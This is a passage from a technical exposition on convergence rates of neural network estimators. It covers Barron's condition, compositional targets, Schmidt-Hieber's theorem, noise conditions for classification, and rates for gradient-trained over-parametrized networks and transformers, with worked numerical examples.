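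No method can do much better, because the target may have a small bump in each cell, up or down, with height of order h^β. Ten noisy responses in a cell are not enough to determine the bump's direction when its height is comparable to the noise in their average. Getting the direction wrong gives a squared error of about h^(2β) in that cell.

With d = 100, the same formula gives 0.76 at a million examples. Reaching 0.01 requires 10^12 examples for d = 10 and 10^102 for d = 100. The rate improves when the target is smoother, but an exponent of one half requires β = d/2, which for 100 inputs means bounded derivatives up to order 50.

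Rectifier networks are piecewise linear, and methods based on piecewise linear functions usually cannot exploit smoothness above 2. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, showed that depth removes this limit. The key step is to approximate x². With τ the tent function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0,

x² ≈ x − τ(x)/4 − τ(τ(x))/16 − ...,

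and after m tent terms the error on [0, 1] is at most 4^(−(m+1)). Five terms give an error of 0.00024, and each term costs one more layer with a few units. Squares give products, as in the staircase network for x_1 x_2, and products give polynomials. A deep network can therefore fit a polynomial in each cell, which is how an estimate exploits higher smoothness.

### Barron's condition

Andrew Barron proposed a condition in 1993 under which the dimension disappears from the exponent. Suppose that the target is a superposition of waves,

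f(x) = ∫ a(ω) cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) dω,

with amplitudes a(ω) ≥ 0, and that inputs have length at most 1. Barron's condition is that

C = ∫ |ω| a(ω) dω

is finite. High frequencies may occur, but only with small amplitudes.

Under this condition, some network with k threshold units approximates f with a mean squared error of at most 4C²/k. The proof has two steps. First, write each wave as a staircase with infinitely many steps:

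cos(z + θ) − cos θ = −∫ sin(t + θ) dt, with t running from 0 to z.

With z = ω·x, this is a weighted combination of threshold units that switch at levels t between −|ω| and |ω|. The absolute weights sum to at most 2|ω|. Integrating over all the waves gives f(x) − f(0) as a combination of threshold units with total absolute weight W ≤ 2C.

The other step replaces infinitely many units with k random ones, each drawn with probability proportional to its absolute weight and given output weight W/k or −W/k, matching the sign of its original weight. The expected output at x is f(x) − f(0), and the constant c_0 adds f(0). The network is an average of k independent variables between −W and W, so its variance at x is at most W²/k, and this bound also holds on average over X. Some choice of k units has error no larger than the expected error, so a network with error at most 4C²/k exists.

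Estimating k units with d inputs adds about kd log n/n to the squared error. The total is smallest when k is about C√(n/(d log n)), which gives a squared error of order C√(d log n/n), or n^(−1/2) up to the logarithm. Barron proved this rate for least-squares networks in 1994. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million examples give a squared error of 0.001 in any dimension.

Farago and Lugosi derived a classification rate of n^(−1/4) for the same targets. By the plug-in inequality, the approximation error is at most 2√(4C²/k) = 4C/√k. The estimation error of the classifier that minimises the number of training errors is of order √(kd log n/n). With k = √n, both terms are of order n^(−1/4), apart from the factor √(d log n), so halving the bound takes about sixteen times as much data. The universally consistent schedule k_n = √n therefore also reaches this rate whenever Barron's condition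 holds, and the learner does not need to know C or whether it is finite.

The dimension can return through C. The function

g(u) = (3/(2√2)) (sin u + ⅓ sin 3u)

stays between −1 and 1, but its two amplitudes add up to √2. A product of d such functions, one per coordinate, also stays between −1 and 1, while its amplitudes add up to 2^(d/2). That is 32 for ten inputs and about 10^15 for a hundred, and C is larger still, because every frequency in the product has length at least √d. The bound 4C²/k is then useless for any network one could build. As *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* puts it, the condition basically requires the target to become smoother as d grows.

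The condition is also not necessary for a good approximation. In the middle-third example η jumps, so C is infinite, yet two threshold units represent η exactly.

### Targets built from functions of few variables

Another way to escape the dimension is to assume that the target is a composition, such as

m(x) = g(h_1(x_1, x_2), h_2(x_3, x_4)).

This function has four inputs, but each of its parts has only two. Seven levels of two-variable functions can combine 100 inputs. If every part has a bounded slope, the rate is the same as for two variables, n^(−2/4), which is 0.001 at a million examples.

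Deep networks suit such targets because a composition of networks is itself a network. Small networks can approximate h_1, h_2 and g, and composing them gives a network that approximates the target. If the slope of g is bounded, the total error is at most a constant times the errors of the inner networks, plus the error of the outer network. The number of weights needed therefore depends on how hard it is to approximate functions of two variables, even if the target has four or a hundred inputs. The least-squares fit can find which inputs belong together, so the learner does not have to know the grouping in advance.

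In the general version, level i of the composition consists of functions of at most t_i variables with smoothness β_i. A rough outer function amplifies the errors inside it. If g has smoothness ½, an inner error of 0.01 can change the output by about 0.1. Schmidt-Hieber therefore multiplies β_i by min(β_j, 1) for every later level j to obtain an effective smoothness β_i*, and the rate is

φ_n = the largest of n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)) over all levels i.

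If g has smoothness ½ and h_1 and h_2 have bounded slopes, the effective smoothness of h_1 and h_2 is ½, and the squared error at a million examples rises from 0.001 to 0.01. Adding up many variables does not slow the rate, because a sum is infinitely smooth. An additive target f_1(x_1) + ... + f_d(x_d) therefore has the same rate as a function of one variable.

The table gives the squared error at a million examples, without constants or logarithms.

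| Assumption on the target | Rate | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded slope | n^(−2/(2 + d)) | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Smoothness 2 | n^(−4/(4 + d)) | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Barron's condition | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Composition of functions of two variables with bounded slopes | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Sum of functions of one variable with bounded slopes | n^(−2/3) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Kohler and Krzyżak proved a first theorem of this kind in 2017, for parts with smoothness at most 1. Bauer and Kohler extended it in 2019 to smoother parts, using sufficiently smooth activations. Schmidt-Hieber treated rectifiers, with inputs in the unit cube and standard normal noise. The estimator minimises the average squared error over a class of networks that meets these conditions:

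- The depth L is at least a constant times log n and at most of order nφ_n.
- Every hidden layer has at least of order nφ_n units.
- The number of nonzero weights is of order nφ_n log n.
- No weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the outputs stay below a constant at least as large as the bound on the target.

The estimator's expected squared error is then at most a constant times φ_n L log² n, or a constant times φ_n log³ n when L is of order log n. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that φ_n is the minimax rate if no function in the composition takes more variables than the input or any earlier level has.

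For the composition with four inputs and a million examples, the theorem requires about 120 layers. Ignoring constants, it suggests 1,000 units per layer and about 14,000 nonzero weights, out of roughly 120 million in a fully connected network of that shape. The factor log³ n is about 2,600, which raises the rate from 0.001 to 2.6. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithmic factors are probably an artefact of the proof.

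The bound on the weights is unusual because earlier approximation results often needed weights that grow with the sample size. For example, one construction approximates x² using two logistic units with output weights in the thousands. The construction with tent functions avoids such large weights.

The third condition requires the learner to know φ_n, and hence the smoothness and structure of the target. Penalising the number of nonzero weights might remove this requirement, but the paper does not prove that it does. For classifiers that minimise training errors, structural risk minimisation already removes the corresponding requirement.

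### Depth or sparsity

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem uses networks in which almost all connections are missing, with the number of nonzero weights as the tuning parameter. According to Kohler and colleagues, Kohler and Langer reached the same rate in 2021 with fully connected networks, so the rate does not require sparsity.

A fully connected network of width w and depth L has about w²L weights. Its VC dimension is of order (wL)² up to logarithms, so its estimation error in squared loss is of order (wL)²/n. Lu and co-workers showed in 2020 that such networks approximate a β-smooth function of t variables with squared error of order (wL)^(−4β/t), up to logarithms. The two errors are equal when (wL)² = n^(t/(2β + t)), and both are then n^(−2β/(2β + t)). A learner can therefore control complexity by limiting the network's width or depth instead of deleting connections.

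Depth has to grow with rectifier units because they produce curvature only by stacking layers. Logistic units are already curved, so the theorem on gradient descent in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* uses a fixed depth, which is five layers when there are ten inputs and the target has bounded slope.

Schmidt-Hieber compared networks with wavelet estimators, which approximate a function by a sum of fixed localised waves. For targets h(x_1 + ... + x_d) with h of smoothness α ≤ 1, networks achieve the rate n^(−2α/(2α + 1)) up to logarithms, while wavelets cannot converge faster than n^(−2α/(2α + d)). With α = 1, ten inputs and a million examples, these expressions equal 0.0001 and 0.1. One hidden layer is enough for this advantage, because the target varies in a single direction and the layer can approximate it with a staircase function along that direction.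 Wavelets cannot align their steps with that direction.

### Faster rates for classification

A good estimate of the posterior gives a good classifier, but the plug-in inequality loses a square root. Tsybakov's noise condition limits the loss by assuming that η is rarely close to one half:

P{0 < |η(X) − ½| ≤ t} ≤ C_0 t^α for every t > 0.

When η(x) = x and X is uniform on [0, 1], the probability that η(X) is within t of one half is 2t, so α = 1. The condition imposes no restriction when α = 0, and a posterior that stays at least a fixed distance from one half satisfies it for every α.

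Let r² be the mean squared error of the estimated posterior, and again split the points by whether η is within δ of one half. The noise condition limits what the points near one half can add, so

L(g) − L* ≤ 2r²/δ + 2C_0 δ^(1+α).

The best δ is of order r^(2/(2+α)), and the excess risk is then at most of order (r²)^((1+α)/(2+α)). Ko and Huo take this bound from a 2007 paper by Audibert and Tsybakov. The exponent of r² rises from ½ at α = 0 towards 1 as α grows. In the example with η(x) = x, a squared error of 10^(−6) guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.0005, while the plug-in inequality gives a bound of 0.002.

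For β-smooth posteriors and inputs with a sufficiently regular density, the minimax excess risk is n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)). At a million examples with β = 1 and d = 10, this is 0.32 for α = 0 and 0.1 for α = 1. In low dimensions the rate can be faster than n^(−1/2).

Ko and Huo claim that network classifiers reach such minimax rates for a wide range of function classes. Their theorem assumes the noise condition, a bounded density on the unit cube and a posterior from a class that is easy to describe. Roughly, ε^(−1/γ) bits are enough to specify any member to within a root mean square distance ε, and networks with about ε^(−1/γ) nonzero weights achieve the same accuracy. For β-smooth functions, γ = β/d. If the minimax rate is n^(−m), the classifier minimises the number of training errors over networks with

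M = n^((2+α)m / (2(1+α)γ))

nonzero weights, up to a constant. The theorem states that it reaches n^(−m), up to logarithms, whenever the exponent in M is at most 1 − m.

For α = 0 and smooth posteriors, a standard calculation agrees with the claimed rate, since the estimation error is of order √(M/n), which equals n^(−m). For α > 0 the claim looks doubtful. The usual estimation error under the noise condition is (M/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)), and the theorem's networks are too large for it to reach n^(−m). For example, d = 1, β = 2 and α = ½ meet the theorem's condition and give m = 0.6 and M = n^0.25, so the estimation error is of order n^(−0.45). At a million examples that is about 0.002, eight times the claimed 0.00025. The posterior η(x) = ½ + ½(x − ½)|x − ½| illustrates the problem. Near x = ½ the labels are almost random, and the minimiser uses its spare units to fit chance majorities there.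 This objection, too, is an independent calculation and not a published criticism.

Like Farago and Lugosi's theorem, this one covers only an exact minimiser of the training errors.

### Rates for gradient descent

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem also covers networks that do not minimize the training error. Let Δ_n be the expected amount by which a network's training error exceeds the lowest training error in the class. If Δ_n is larger than the bound φ_n L log² n, the squared error of the estimator is of the same order as Δ_n. A trained network in this class therefore achieves the optimal rate, up to logarithms, only if training almost reaches the global minimum, and no one has proved that gradient descent does this.

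The known rates for gradient descent apply to other networks, which have so many units that good features are present from the start. Drews and Kohler (2023), in *Analysis of the expected L2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, obtained a squared error of about n^(−1/(1+d)) for targets with smoothness between ½ and 1. This rate is nearly optimal only for smoothness ½. For a target with bounded slope, ten inputs and a million examples, it gives 0.28, while the optimal rate gives 0.1. If the target is a sum of functions of d* variables each, a modified network achieves the rate with d* in place of d.

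*On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) improved this rate to n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε), for every ε > 0 and every smoothness β of at least ½. The inputs must be bounded and the responses very light-tailed, with E exp(cY²) finite for some c > 0. The number of small networks computed in parallel grows polynomially with n, but with a very large exponent. For ten inputs and a regression function with bounded slope, the theorem uses more than n^1,300,000 small networks, each with five layers of 288 units.

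The newest result, from *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer, 2026), removes the ε. The method randomly prunes a fully connected logistic network before training, so that each unit above the first layer keeps connections to r randomly chosen units in the layer below. The output weights start at 0, and the other weights start at values drawn uniformly from fixed or slowly growing intervals.

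Training then chooses its own step sizes. Each step starts with size 1/n, and the procedure halves this until the training error falls by at least half the step size times the squared length of the gradient, or until the step reaches a set minimum. Training stops when the step sizes add up to 1, which takes at least n steps. The result, clipped to ±c log n, has an expected squared error of at most a constant times

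(log n)^(4dL + 3) n^(−2β/(2β+d))

under the same assumptions on inputs and responses.

The logarithmic factor matters in practice. For one input, a target with bounded slope and one hidden layer, the factor is (log n)^7. At a million examples this is about 10^8, while n^(−2/3) is 0.0001, so their product is about 10,000. The width must also exceed n^26. With ten inputs, the theorem needs at least four layers and r = 484, and the width must exceed n raised to the power 40 billion.

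In simulations with one input and 100 to 400 examples, Kohler and colleagues used a width of 2,000, four layers and r = 8. With 100 examples and the higher noise level, the median squared error was 0.0086, compared with 0.0136 for an ordinary network with three hidden layers and 0.0076 for a smoothing spline. With 400 examples, the errors were 0.0035, 0.0037 and 0.0033, respectively. The procedure is usable at moderate sizes, but the experiment does not test the theorem, because the networks are far smaller than the theorem requires and the target has a jump, so it is not smooth. The sum of the step sizes worked like a smoothing parameter, and the error was higher when the sum was 0.1 or 1 than when it was 0.5.

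Their other theorem concerns data with few underlying dimensions. If the distance from X to a bounded surface of dimension d* is always at most n^(−1/(2β+d*)), divided by a power of log n, the rate is n^(−2β/(2β+d*)) up to logarithms. If a hundred measurements lie this close to a two-dimensional surface, the exponent is therefore the same as for two variables. The initial range of the input weights depends on β and d*, which the learner does not know, so in the simulations they chose this range using held-out data.

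For compositions, gradient descent has a proved rate only with networks of exponential size. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier* studies transformers, which process a sequence of words and let each position use information from the others. If the posterior is a composition of functions of K variables with smoothness β, the excess risk is at most of order

n^(−β/(2(2β+K))) or n^(−1/6), whichever is larger,

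times (log n)³. With β = 1 and K = 2, the first expression is 0.18 at a million examples. The classifier averages more than exp((log n)³ √n) small transformers, which for 100 examples is over 10^424. An earlier paper, Gurevych, Kohler and Şahin (2021), in *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer*, proved similar rates for a least-squares fit.

The paper on trained transformers doubles the exponent in the rate under the extra condition that, for every n, the odds in favour of the likelier label exceed n^(1/3) with probability at least 1 − n^(−1/3). For a fixed distribution, letting n grow shows that these odds are infinite with probability one, so the labels have no noise. Since the posterior is continuous and the inputs are bounded, there is also a gap between the two classes. The faster rate therefore covers only very easy problems.

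As in the consistency proofs, these rates do not require training the inner weights. However, the sampling argument for Barron's condition draws the units from a distribution that depends on the target. Barron proved that if k functions are fixed in advance, the squared error of their best combination cannot fall faster than k^(−2/d) over the whole class. With ten inputs and k = 1,000, this is 0.25, compared with 0.001 for adapted units, both up to constants. Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2022 that learning even a single rectifier from random features requires either the number of units or the size of the output weights to grow exponentially with d.

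Braun and co-workers nevertheless proved a rate of n^(−1/2), up to logarithms, for shallow logistic networks trained by gradient descent. They assume that the Fourier transform of the target decays fast enough, and they choose the distribution of the random starting weights to suit this assumption. Kohler and Krzyżak conclude that the practical relevance of the lower bound for random features is unclear. Nitanda and Suzuki obtained minimax rates in 2021 for averaged stochastic gradient descent in the lazy regime, but they measure smoothness with the network's neural tangent kernel and do not specify how large the width must be.

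Mean-field theory describes a wide network by the distribution of its units and follows that distribution during training, so the features can change. So far, most of its results concern shallow networks in the limit of infinite width.
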